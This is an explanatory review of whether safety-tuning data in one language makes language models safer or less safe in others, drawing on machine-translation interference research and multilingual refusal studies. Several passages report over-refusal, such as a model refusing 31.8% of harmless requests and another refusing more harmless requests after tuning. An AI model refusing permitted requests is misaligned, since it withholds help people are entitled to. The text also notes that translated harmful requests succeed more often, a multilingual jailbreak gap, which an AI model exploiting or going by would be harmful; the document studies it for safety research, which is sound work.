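# Does safety training data in one language help or harm safety in others?

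## What safety data is, and what counts as help or harm

Large language models learn from text in many languages, but developers teach them to refuse harmful requests mostly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Röttger and colleagues, in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that training methods and tests also favour English. As a result, models are safer in some languages than in others. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), the open model Olmo 3.1 gave no harmful answers to 200 harmful requests in English, but gave harmful answers 13.7% of the time when those requests were translated into other languages. Developers can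 add safety examples in more languages, but nobody can write them for every language, so it matters how examples in one language affect safety in the others.

Suppose a team has tuned a model for safety in English and can pay for 3,000 more examples. Many of its new customers write in Italian, so the team considers Italian examples. These would probably make the model safer in Italian. They might also make it safer in Swahili, which some customers write and for which the team has no examples. Or they might leave safety in Swahili unchanged and make the model less safe in English. The team could instead buy Swahili examples or more English ones. To choose, it needs a way to score safety in each language and a baseline to compare the scores with.

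### Safety data and safety tuning

Safety data are training examples that pair a harmful or borderline request with the answer the developer wants. That answer is often a refusal, but a model trained almost entirely on refusals can learn to refuse too much, so developers also include harmless requests with proper answers. The training mix used by Neuwinger and colleagues contained about 208,000 harmful requests with refusals, about 201,000 harmless ones with answers, and 1.85 million examples of ordinary instructions. Many of the harmless requests differ from harmful ones by only a phrase. The researchers removed the dangerous phrase from a request, translated the remaining template, and filled the gap once with a harmful phrase and once with an innocent one.

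Safety tuning is further training of a trained model on safety data. In supervised fine-tuning, each example has one answer, and training raises the probability that the model produces it, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Preference tuning adds a bad answer for contrast. Its most common form in this field, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs one chosen and one rejected answer to every request. It trains the model to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one by a wider margin than a frozen copy made before DPO began.

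Krasnodębska and colleagues used refusals from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 as the chosen answers and harmful answers from a copy of the same model that no longer refuses as the rejected ones. They kept only the pairs whose labels automatic safety classifiers confirmed. Neuwinger and colleagues sampled both answers from the model they were training. In their pairs, a refusal is the chosen answer if the request is harmful and the rejected answer if the request is harmless. Only 5,088 of their 58,272 pairs concern harmful requests, because after supervised fine-tuning the model hardly ever gave a harmful answer that could serve as the rejected one.

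Either kind of training can change all of a model's weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. Developers can later remove the adapter, swap it for another or merge it into the original weights.

### Scoring safety in one language

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. A lower rate means a safer model. Krasnodębska and colleagues test each language with 1,400 requests, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm. Two classifiers label every answer, and a third model's label settles any disagreement.

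ASR depends a good deal on who labels the answers. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models relabel a sample of their answers and found only moderate agreement on which attacks had succeeded, although ASR fell over the full course of safety tuning under every judge. It is therefore safer to compare ASRs within a study than between studies.

A low ASR can also result from poor language ability. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, sorted answers into safe, unsafe and invalid, using "invalid" for irrelevant or incoherent replies. Invalid replies do not count as unsafe, so a model that gets worse at Swahili can appear to get safer in it.

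A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of translated harmful requests but also refused 31.8% of the matching harmless ones. The refusal figure may be somewhat too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

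A high-resource language has a lot of text in a model's original training data, and a low-resource language has little. Developers seldom publish those amounts, so researchers estimate them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Deng and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below that. In the team's problem, Italian is therefore high-resource and Swahili is low-resource. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) still use these cut-offs in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, but they warn that a model from a Chinese laboratory has probably seen more Chinese than the archive suggests.

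Papers apply resource labels differently. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) places Swahili in the middle group because it has more curated datasets than Hausa. Krasnodębska and colleagues, who study twelve European languages, count Polish and Czech as low-resource, so their findings about "low-resource languages" may not hold for Swahili.

### The effect of one language on another

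Let *a* be the language of the added safety data and *b* the language of the test. The effect of *a* on *b* is the relative fall in ASR:

effect of *a* on *b* = (ASR in *b* before − ASR in *b* after) ÷ ASR in *b* before

A positive number means the model became safer in *b*. When *a* and *b* differ, a positive number is called positive transfer and a negative one interference. The formula is adapted from *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues, 2022), which uses test loss instead of ASR to evaluate translation models.

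Here is how the team's purchase might turn out. The figures are invented.

| Test language | ASR before | ASR after 3,000 Italian examples | Effect of the Italian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10% | 4% | +60% |
| English | 4% | 5% | −25% |
| Swahili | 30% | 24% | +20% |

The Italian data improved safety in Swahili, a held-out language (one that the team tests but has no safety data for), and harmed it in English. Per hundred harmful requests, the model gave six fewer harmful answers in Swahili and one more in English. The English loss looks larger than the Swahili gain in the last column because relative effects exaggerate small changes where the starting level is low. Relative effects are useful for comparing languages that start from very different levels, but judging the trade also requires the absolute changes.

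The exaggeration becomes extreme when the starting unsafe rate is very low. In the 2023 tests by Deng and colleagues, ChatGPT gave 2 unsafe answers out of 315 in English, a rate of 0.63%. One more unsafe answer would have registered as an effect of −50%. Olmo 3.1 started at zero in English, so its effect cannot be calculated. Most models have their lowest unsafe rates in English, which leaves the fewest unsafe answers there to measure harm against.

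The effect also depends on which language is used for training and which for testing. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one language at a time and tested each resulting model in all twelve languages. English data cut the ASR in Latvian by 89%, while Latvian data cut the ASR in English by 53%. *Interference Matrix* (Alastruey, Janeiro et al., 2025) found the same asymmetry in small text-reading models trained on pairs drawn from 83 languages. Italian's effect on Swahili therefore has to be measured separately from Swahili's effect on Italian, and a study of *n* languages has a full *n*-by-*n* table of effects to fill.

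### Help compared with what?

The word "before" in the formula means that it compares the model with the new data against the model without it. A team with money to spend also has other comparisons to make, and studies often fail to separate them. The experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues is useful here because every single-language run used the same number of preference pairs, 2,889, which is close to the imaginary team's budget. These are the results for Latvian.

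| Safety data added to the 8B model | ASR in Latvian |
|---|---|
| None | 53.89% |
| 2,889 Italian pairs | 25.75% |
| 2,889 Latvian pairs | 8.07% |
| 2,889 English pairs | 6.16% |

Adding the Italian pairs cut the Latvian ASR by 52% compared with adding no data. This comparison is enough to show that the Italian data did not put Latvian speakers at greater risk.

Italian pairs left the attack success rate (ASR) more than three times as high as the same number of pairs in Latvian, the test language, did. This comparison measures how well one language can substitute for another, and a team would make it when deciding whether it can do without Latvian examples.

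The Italian pairs left an ASR four times as high as the English pairs did for the same budget. If the English result replaces "before" in the formula, the effect of choosing Italian is −318%. The same 25.75% can therefore be correctly read as help when compared with doing nothing and as harm when compared with using English data.

Each of these figures comes from only one training run. The gap between the English and the Latvian pairs is about 27 answers out of 1,400, too few to show that English data is better for Latvian than Latvian data. The gap between Italian and English is ten times as large.

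The starting model matters more. Krasnodębska and colleagues began with a copy of Llama whose refusals other developers had deliberately removed, so it gave harmful answers to 75% of the English requests and 54% of the Latvian ones. With such a model, almost any refusal data will look helpful compared with adding none, and interference in English will be hard to see. A team whose model already refuses well in English has much more safety to lose, and it cannot use this table to estimate that risk.

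The comparison with no added data has another weakness, because any change might come mostly from the extra training rather than from the refusals in it. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that even harmless training examples shift a model's safety, and by different amounts in different languages. A cautious team would therefore also train a copy of the model on 3,000 harmless Italian examples containing no refusals and measure how much the ASR changes.

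Studies most often leave the comparison with English-only training incomplete. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on 44 languages and compared them with the untuned models. On one of their two test sets, the average ASR of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 15.9% to 1.7%, but this result does not show what the same amount of English data would have achieved. Krasnodębska and colleagues did compare English-only training with training on all twelve of their languages. In their 70-billion-parameter model, the average ASR over the six lower-resource languages was 9.06% after the English-only training and 0.77% after the multilingual training. However, the multilingual set contained twelve times as much data (34,668 pairs, compared with 2,889), so the two runs cannot separate the effect of the eleven additional languages from the effect of the extra data.

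"The same budget" can also mean the same amount of money, which changes the comparison again. English safety examples are plentiful, but Onuoha and colleagues found no safety data on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Swahili, so a team that wants such examples must commission or translate them. If a good Swahili example costs three times as much as an English one, the fair comparison is between 1,000 Swahili examples and 3,000 English ones.

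### Three views of the answer

Researchers hold three broad views of what the team should expect from its Italian examples. The transfer view is that a model learns to refuse in a way that depends little on language, so Italian examples should make it safer in English and Swahili too. The interference view is that tuning on Italian can overwrite part of what keeps the model safe in the other languages, because they all share the same weights. The own-data view is that whatever carries over is too little or too uneven to rely on, so a model becomes dependably safe in Swahili only with Swahili safety data.

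## What machine translation found when languages share one model

Long before anyone tuned a language model for safety, developers of translation software had to consider whether training data in one language helps or harms performance in others. In the mid-2010s they began to replace separate neural networks for each language pair and direction with a single network for all of them. This saved work, since translating directly between any two of 100 languages would take 9,900 separate models. It also made it easy to measure transfer, where data in one language improves translation in another, and interference, where it makes translation worse. Researchers could train one model on Swahili and English alone, train another on many languages together, and compare their Swahili translations.

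### A single model for 103 languages

*Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest of the early experiments. Researchers at Google trained one network on about 25 billion sentence pairs from the web, each matching an English sentence with its translation in one of 102 other languages. Some languages had up to 2 billion pairs and others only about 35,000. The network had some 400 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For comparison, they also trained separate models for translating each language to and from English, many of them almost as large as the shared one.

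The table shows BLEU scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The scores are averaged over the 25 languages with the most training data, the 52 in the middle and the 25 with the least. The shared models used a sampling temperature of 5, which increases the share of training examples that come from languages with little data.

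| Direction and model | 25 largest | 52 middle | 25 smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| From English, separate models | 29.34 | 17.50 | 11.72 |
| From English, one model for both directions | 28.03 | 16.91 | 12.75 |
| From English, one model for this direction only | 28.75 | 17.32 | 12.98 |
| Into English, separate models | 37.61 | 31.41 | 21.63 |
| Into English, one model for both directions | 33.85 | 30.25 | 26.96 |
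| Into English, one model for this direction only | 36.61 | 33.66 | 30.56 |

Compared with separate models, one shared model translated worse for the languages with the most data and better for those with the least. When the shared model handled both directions, translation from English got 1.3 points worse for the high-data languages and 1.0 point better for the low-data ones. Translation into English got 3.8 points worse for the high-data languages and 5.3 points better for the low-data ones. When the shared model was trained only to translate into English, the low-data languages gained 8.9 points over their separate models, the middle group also improved, and the high-data languages lost only 1.0 point.

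Arivazhagan and colleagues also trained models on 10, 25 and 50 languages. In the ten languages common to all the models, quality fell as the number of languages grew. Translation between pairs the model had not been trained on mostly improved. From the 10-language to the 102-language model, the score for German to French rose from 11.15 to 14.24 and Yiddish to German from 8.97 to 20.00, although French to Chinese fell from 15.07 to 11.83. These untrained pairs are the closest translation equivalent of a held-out language in safety tuning. The results suggest that a wider mix of languages can help languages outside the training data while slightly lowering quality in those inside it.

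A language with little training text does not always benefit from sharing a model with another language. *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov, 2020) compared small text-reading models trained on one language with models trained on that language and English. Telugu had only about 300,000 sentences, yet the shared model was worse at recognising names in Telugu text than the Telugu-only model (76.2 against 82.1 on a 100-point scale). Swahili, with about 200,000 sentences, gained a point from sharing. The researchers also cut French from 16 million sentences to 100,000. With all its data, French scored higher alone (88.0 against 86.5), but with the reduced set it scored higher alongside English (83.2 against 81.7). Their explanation is that a model trained on very little text starts to memorise it, and adding a second language counteracts this.

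### Many input languages and one output language

Small languages gained far more in translation into English than out of it. Arivazhagan and colleagues attribute this to the shared output language. When every translation is into English, Hindi and Welsh sentence pairs both give the model practice in writing English, so a language with 35,000 pairs benefits from the billions of English sentences paired with other languages.

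In the opposite direction, from English into other languages, each output language is a separate task. Learning to write good Finnish teaches a model little about writing Zulu. The extra data does improve how well the model reads English, but that was seldom the difficulty. This fits the table, where a shared model trained only on translation from English scored just 1.3 BLEU points higher than separate models on the smallest languages. This explanation is an interpretation of the scores, and the researchers did not test it separately. BLEU scores are also not strictly comparable across output languages, because they depend on how a language builds its words.

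### How much room the model has

The large languages' losses may be due to capacity dilution, which means that a model with a fixed number of parameters has fewer for each language as more languages are added. To test this, Arivazhagan and colleagues built models with 1.3 billion parameters. A version with more layers scored 29.46, 17.67 and 12.52 when translating from English, slightly better than the separate models in all three groups. A version with wider layers and the same number of parameters scored only 11.14 in the smallest languages, below the separate models, so the shape of the network mattered as well as its size.

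Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues at Facebook soon found the same pattern outside translation and called it the "curse of multilinguality". In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), they trained models to fill in missing words and then tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially in languages with little text. Beyond that, accuracy fell in every language, and overall accuracy dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Widening the network restored a 30-language model to the accuracy of the 7-language one. It did not fully restore the accuracy of the 100-language model, which also had to spread a fixed-size vocabulary over many more languages.

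These experiments changed several things at once: the number of languages, the total data and each language's share of it. Shaham and colleagues varied them one at a time. Their measure of interference is the original of the formula for attack success rate in the previous section:

interference = (loss of the separate model − loss of the shared model) ÷ loss of the separate model

The loss measures how improbable the model finds the correct translation, so lower is better. If the separate model has a loss of 2.0 and the shared model has a loss of 2.2, the result is −10%, and a negative number again means interference. The baseline here is a model trained only on the language's own data, whereas the safety formula's baseline is a model without the new data, so a positive result is harder to achieve in translation.

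In the clearest case, 15 million English–Spanish pairs made up 20% of the training data. Interference was severe in models with 11 and 44 million parameters and absent at 176 million. At 705 million, Spanish clearly gained from the other languages. The effect depended on the size of the model relative to the data. A model a quarter of the size, trained on a quarter of the Spanish pairs, crossed from gain to loss at the same point. This may also explain the losses at Google, where a model with 400 million parameters was trained on 25 billion pairs. In translation into English, only the smallest of the four models showed any interference.

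Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the view that dilution is real but affordable. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on general language models with up to 8 billion parameters and fitted this equation to the loss in each language:

loss = L∞ + A × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × K^ψ ÷ D^β

*K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of data in the language being tested. L∞ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated. The exponent φ is 0.11, so a model needs slightly more parameters as languages are added. The exponent ψ is −0.04, so each language needs slightly less data of its own because the others help. By this equation, a developer who quadruples the number of languages can keep the loss in each one unchanged with 1.4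 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total data, which is 32% less data per language.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found even less of a penalty in models with 3 billion parameters. They kept the amount of English data constant and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the researchers gave small languages a larger share of the data, the loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. They attribute this rise to the low quality of much of the text in those languages.

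The penalty remains large in very small models. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) trained a network of 1.49 million parameters to correct informal spellings, such as "tmrw" for "tomorrow", in up to twelve languages. In the ten languages where the model was at all useful, the average score peaked with two languages and was 40% lower with twelve. The score fell by 52% when the total amount of training data was fixed, so an increase in data cannot have caused the decline. But with a fixed total, each of the twelve languages gets only a twelfth of the data, and Rahbar acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of limited capacity from that of less training in each language. The other two languages, Spanish and Italian, had the fewest corrections to learn from, and their scores improved when the model was trained on more languages.

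A second 2026 experiment avoids this problem. *Pixel language models* read text as images, and *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) reports that performance fell on all five benchmarks as languages were added, even though the data and computation for each language stayed the same. A larger model more than made up the loss. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meaning needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Performance still declined in the paper's experiments, and the decline varied with the data, the computation and the method of evaluation.

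Limited model capacity may not be the only cause of interference. Wang and colleagues compared the changes that different languages make to a model's weights during training. Early on, the changes that improved Arabic partly opposed those that improved English, while French and English conflicted less. Giving each language its own copy of some layers removed most of the interference, and average scores for recognising names rose from 84.7 to 86.5, almost the level of single-language models. But it also removed most of the transfer between languages. When models were trained on the task in one language and tested in another, their scores fell from 57.4 to 13.8.

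### How much of the data each language gets

A developer with a fixed model and fixed data can still decide how often training draws on each language. The standard rule, in the form that Shaham and colleagues give, is:

probability of drawing language *l* ∝ (*D_l* ÷ total data)^(1/*T*)

*D_l* is the amount of data in the language and *T* is the sampling temperature. At *T* = 1, each language keeps its natural share, and higher values make the shares more equal. If one language has 100 times as much data as another, the smaller one supplies 1% of the examples at *T* = 1, 9% at *T* = 2 and 28% at *T* = 5. Arivazhagan and colleagues print the exponent as *T* instead of 1/*T*. This must be a slip, because they say *T* = 100 gives an almost equal split, which only 1/*T* produces. The same rule can set the mix of languages in safety data.

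In the Google experiment, keeping the natural shares (*T* = 1) worked badly for small languages. Translation from English into the 25 smallest scored 6.24, about half of what separate models achieved, compared with 12.75 at *T* = 5. Raising *T* from 5 to 100 added only 0.12 points for these languages and lowered the score for the largest languages by 0.83. Shaham and colleagues later found that even 5 is often too high. In their two larger models, values of 1 or 2 were often better for both large and small languages.

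The number of languages mattered much less than each language's share of the training data. Shaham and colleagues trained models on English–Spanish data plus a total of 15.2 million sentence pairs from one, four or fourteen other languages. Using more languages helped Spanish slightly when there were few Spanish pairs. With the full Spanish data and a larger model, the difference largely disappeared.

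When Wang and colleagues cut the French or Russian data to 100,000 sentences, however, sharing a model with those languages still lowered English performance about as much. English scored 78.6 on recognising names when trained alongside the full French data and 78.4 alongside the reduced set. If the same holds for safety tuning, even a small batch of Italian examples could harm safety in other languages.

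### Whether related languages help more

Shaham and colleagues found that French helped Spanish more than Chinese did when Spanish had only 118,000 sentence pairs and the model was large enough. With the full 15.2 million pairs, the choice of partner language hardly mattered. Foroutan and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on Slavic languages with either English or Russian as the main language. The two worked equally well until the main language took up more than half of the data. Russian was slightly better only when the other languages had very little data left, and English and Russian together beat either one alone.

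Studies disagree about which similarities between languages reduce interference. In the small models that Alastruey and colleagues trained on pairs of languages, languages with the same script interfered with each other less, but belonging to the same language family made no clear difference. Longpre and colleagues found that sharing a script and sharing a family both helped, and that script had the larger effect. On their scale, where zero means no transfer and negative numbers mean interference, pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. They suggest that languages in the same script benefit from sharing pieces of words. The pixel models provide a test of this idea because they have no vocabulary of word pieces. In those models, new languages in a familiar script did as much damage as languages in new scripts.

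Similarity to English also poorly predicts how much English helps another language. In one comparison by Longpre and colleagues, English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages, more than any other language was, and many of those 19 are not closely related to English. English gained less from other languages than they gained from it.

### When the model is already trained

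Nearly all of this research trained models from scratch, whereas safety tuning adjusts a model that is already trained. The translation experiment closest to safety tuning reverses one of the main findings from 2019. In *Asymmetric Conflict and Synergy in Post-training for LLM-based Multilingual Machine Translation*, Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2025) used LoRA adapters to tune language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 4,000 examples per language. They compared one adapter shared by up to 50 languages with a separate adapter for each language.

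Sharing one adapter across languages improved translation from English but worsened translation into English. Even in a 13-billion-parameter model already trained on text in all 50 languages, the shared adapter scored 7.7 to 10.6 COMET points lower into English, depending on the group of languages, and up to 0.9 points higher from English. COMET is an automatic rating of translation quality that runs roughly from 0 to 100. More parameters and more multilingual text in the original training reduced the loss into English but did not eliminate it. Zheng and colleagues ruled out the small size of the adapters as the cause. They suspect the loss occurs because these models, unlike older translation systems, have no separate component for processing the input, but they did not test this.

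Other tuning experiments are more encouraging. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) describes models trained on the same mathematics problems in English and up to seven other languages. The first extra language brought the largest improvement across the eleven test languages, and each further one added a little more. Studies disagree on whether those further languages are needed. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) cites some in which one to three languages were enough to trigger transfer and others in which more languages kept helping.

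### Five predictions for safety tuning

If safety behaves like translation, experiments with safety data should find the following.

1. Languages with little safety data of their own gain the most from safety data in other languages. English, which has the most, gains the least and may lose. There will be exceptions, as there were for Telugu.

2. Interference shrinks as models grow. It should be plain in small models and slight or absent in models with many billions of parameters.

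3. A language's share of the safety data matters more than the number of languages in the mix. English should stay safe while English examples remain a substantial part of the data, and a moderate boost for small languages should achieve nearly as much as an equal split.

4. Related languages, and languages in the same script, help each other more than distant ones do, but mainly where the language in question has little or no safety data. Italian examples should therefore do more for Romanian than for Amharic if the team has no data in either, and the difference should fade once it has plenty in both.

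5. The decision to refuse carries over between languages better than the ability to phrase the refusal in the user's language. The decision resembles translation into English, because requests arrive in many languages and the right outcome is the same. The phrasing resembles translation out of English. A model that has learned refusals in Italian might decline a harmful request in Swahili but do so in Italian or English.

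The fifth prediction is based on the 2019 results. If safety tuning behaves more like the adapters of Zheng and colleagues, mixing many languages would improve the phrasing but make the decision worse.

### Where the comparison with translation is weak

Safety tuning often uses thousands of examples, while translation systems learn from millions or billions. In the Spanish case, interference had disappeared by the time the model had about 12 parameters per Spanish pair. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the team's 3,000 examples has 2.7 million parameters per example. Much of that capacity is already in use, but 3,000 refusals probably would not fill what remains. If Italian examples do make the model less safe in English, capacity dilution is probably not the reason, and a larger model will not necessarily solve the problem.

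A more likely reason is that the new training overwrites something the model had already learned. Foroutan and colleagues observed this on a small scale when they introduced languages in stages. Each time they added new languages, results in the earlier ones got worse for a while, then recovered because those languages stayed in the training data. If a team tunes a finished model on Italian alone, English results can't recover this way because the new data contains no English. Starting from a finished model also has an advantage, since it may already represent a dangerous request in much the same way in every language. A few examples could then change its behaviour in all of them, which would not be possible with a translation model trained from scratch.

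Refusal is also close to a yes-or-no choice, whereas translation quality varies by degree, and the scores in this research mostly moved by a few points. Refusal is therefore simpler to carry from one language to another than Finnish grammar, so transfer could be much stronger than in translation. But a small change inside the model can also turn the refusal of a borderline request into a harmful answer. Both the gains and the losses in safety could therefore be larger than the translation results suggest.

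## The case that safety learned in one language helps the others

A language model that can answer questions in both Italian and Swahili has already learned that *bomba* and *bomu* mean the same thing, so safety tuning does not have to teach it what a bomb is. On the transfer view, the original training has given the model similar internal representations of a dangerous request in every language it knows well, and safety data only has to teach it to refuse when those representations occur. A model that learns to do this in Italian should then also refuse dangerous requests in the other languages it knows well.

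If this is right, the team with 3,000 examples to buy should choose whichever language is cheapest, probably English, and expect fewer harmful answers in Italian and Swahili too. Researchers can also test three other predictions. The benefit should be largest in languages that the model represents similarly to English. Adding other languages to the safety data should leave English at least as safe as before. The effects of harmful training in one language should spread to the others in the same way.

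Studies of models' internals give some support to the idea that safety learned in one language helps the others. One found that a refusal signal taken from English also works in 14 languages, but *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that refusal signals work across languages only in some architectures.

### English training and toxic text in 17 languages

An early result supporting this view concerned toxic text (insults, hate and obscenity) rather than harmful requests. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models with Direct Preference Optimization on 24,576 English examples. Each example consisted of the opening of a text, a harmless continuation to favour and a toxic one to avoid. They then gave six models about 1,000 provocative openings in each of 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Indonesian,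 and had each model continue every opening 25 times. The table shows how often an automatic classifier flagged at least one of the 25 continuations as toxic.

| Model | Before | After English-only tuning |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

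The rate fell by 59% to 92%, even though all the training examples were in English. It fell least in the larger models, but the researchers had tuned those with small adapters and the two smallest models in full. When they also tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM with an adapter, it stayed more toxic than the fully tuned version, so the training method probably explains at least part of the difference.

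Li and colleagues also looked for the cause inside mGPT. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English comments from the model's internal activations, then searched for neurons whose output pushed the activations in the toxic direction. Of the 100 closest matches, 36 were active when the model continued provocative English openings. Many of these neurons promote related words in several languages. One makes words for propaganda and corruption more likely in English, Russian and other languages. Turning down these 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons by hand reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English preference tuning also made these neurons less active in every language. Korean text became less toxic because the same neurons were also producing toxic Korean.

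### Which languages the English data reached

In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues could predict much of this variation with a test called bilingual sentence retrieval. They took 200 openings that existed in every language and recorded the model's internal representation of each. They then looked for the English representation most similar to that of each opening in, say, Korean. Retrieval accuracy is the share of openings whose closest English match is their own translation.

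Across languages, accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation. In three other models the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. This fits the transfer view, in which English training should have the most effect in the languages that the model represents most like English. But the correlation could have other explanations. Most of the languages with high accuracy are related to English and share its script, and the four that benefited least had the least text in mGPT's original training. These explanations are hard to separate with only 17 languages.

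Li and colleagues tried the test only on toxicity. If it worked for refusals, it would still be useful, because the team could run it on a few hundred Swahili sentences to estimate how much English safety data would help before buying any.

A later study, *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025), shows that English training does not always reduce toxicity, even in English. The researchers tuned models on 300 neutral sentences in one language, with no toxic examples for contrast. In Aya Expanse, a model with 8 billion parameters, the average toxicity score over seven test languages started at 23.1 out of 100. Training on Spanish sentences cut it to 12.6 and German to 13.7, but English raised it to 25.0 and Hindi to 32.6. The researchers conclude that transfer works best between languages that share a script and have a similar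 share of the original training text. Neither factor explains why English did so much worse than Spanish as a training language. However, the English sentences also raised toxicity in English, by 1.4 points, so there was no improvement to carry over, and the experiment provides little evidence about transfer from English.

### From toxic text to refused requests

Avoiding toxic words is a different task from refusing a harmful request. Instructions for making a poison can be polite and contain no words that a toxicity classifier would flag. A model that avoids insults in 17 languages may still write those instructions in all of them, because refusing requires it to recognise the purpose of the request. Li and colleagues drew this distinction, contrasting their result with earlier work in which training models to refuse malicious instructions had carried over poorly, even to a high-resource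 language such as Chinese.

More recent evidence on refusals is better for the transfer view. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 983 English safety examples to tune three models that accept both images and text, then tested the models in ten languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Arabic, Norwegian, Finnish and Russian. These are the average attack success rates for requests whose danger lay mainly in the text.

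| Model | Before | After English-only tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 29.3% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 16.2% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 19.6% | 9.3% |

The averages include English, but even if the English attack success rate had dropped to zero, that would account for at most a seventh of the fall in any of the three models. The other nine languages must therefore have become safer too, on average. For requests whose danger lay mainly in the image, the rate fell by 42% to 73%.

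Some of Gemma's improvement may come from refusing more requests of every kind. It refused 4 of 218 harmless requests before the tuning and 19 afterwards. Qwen, however, refused 15 both times, and its attack success rate still halved.

Shi and colleagues achieved even lower rates by training only the neurons that respond to danger in both English and at least one other language. They chose those neurons without using any Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian or Russian, yet the average rate across these four languages fell in all three models. In Llama, for example, it fell from 18.6% to 3.0% for dangerous text. The only increase was in Llama's rate for Norwegian requests with dangerous images, which rose from 9.5% to 11.1%.

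### Translated questions and translated reasoning

English-only tuning can improve safety in other languages and still be a worse choice than tuning on multilingual data. Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, compared the two in a five-week project on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. The model's developers had trained it to reason in the user's language. Al Sahili suspected that safety examples with English reasoning would not suit a model that reasons in Thai when a user writes in Thai.

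The safety data came from *STAR-1* (2025), a set of about 1,000 English examples in which a model reasons about a safety policy before responding. Al Sahili tuned one copy of the model on the English originals, a second on translated questions with the reasoning still in English, and a third on translations of both. The tests used two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and JBB, in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The scores are the average share of safe answers, as judged by another language model.

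| Safety data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.374 | 0.570 |
| English questions and reasoning | 0.660 | 0.754 |
| Translated questions, English reasoning | 0.805 | 0.832 |
| Translated questions and reasoning | 0.826 | 0.842 |

Training on English data alone raised the average StrongREJECT score across five languages by 0.286, a total gain of 1.43. English could account for at most 1.00 of that, even if it went from no safe answers to only safe ones. The other four languages together must therefore have gained at least 0.43.

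The model tuned on translated questions and reasoning gave more safe answers than the model tuned only on English, often even to English requests. Al Sahili's explanation is that seeing the same safety reasoning in several languages teaches a general procedure, while English data alone might teach a style of refusal particular to English.

A simpler explanation is that the multilingual copies got more training. Al Sahili does not state the size of each training set, but translating about 1,000 examples into each language would produce several thousand, so the multilingual copies probably had up to five times as many examples as the English-only copy. The extra examples were translations of the same requests, so they introduced no new kinds of harm, but they gave the model more practice at refusing. Until someone trains an English-only copy for just as long, the rise from 0.660 to 0.805 is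 weak evidence that a team with a fixed budget should spend it on several languages.

The two multilingual copies presumably had equal numbers of examples, which makes comparing them fairer. Translating the reasoning added only 0.021 on StrongREJECT and 0.010 on JBB. Differences this small, in one model, do not establish that translated reasoning is better. Hindi did not always follow the overall pattern on JBB, and Al Sahili suggests faulty translations or the model's handling of Hindi reasoning as possible causes. The project reports no test of over-refusal.

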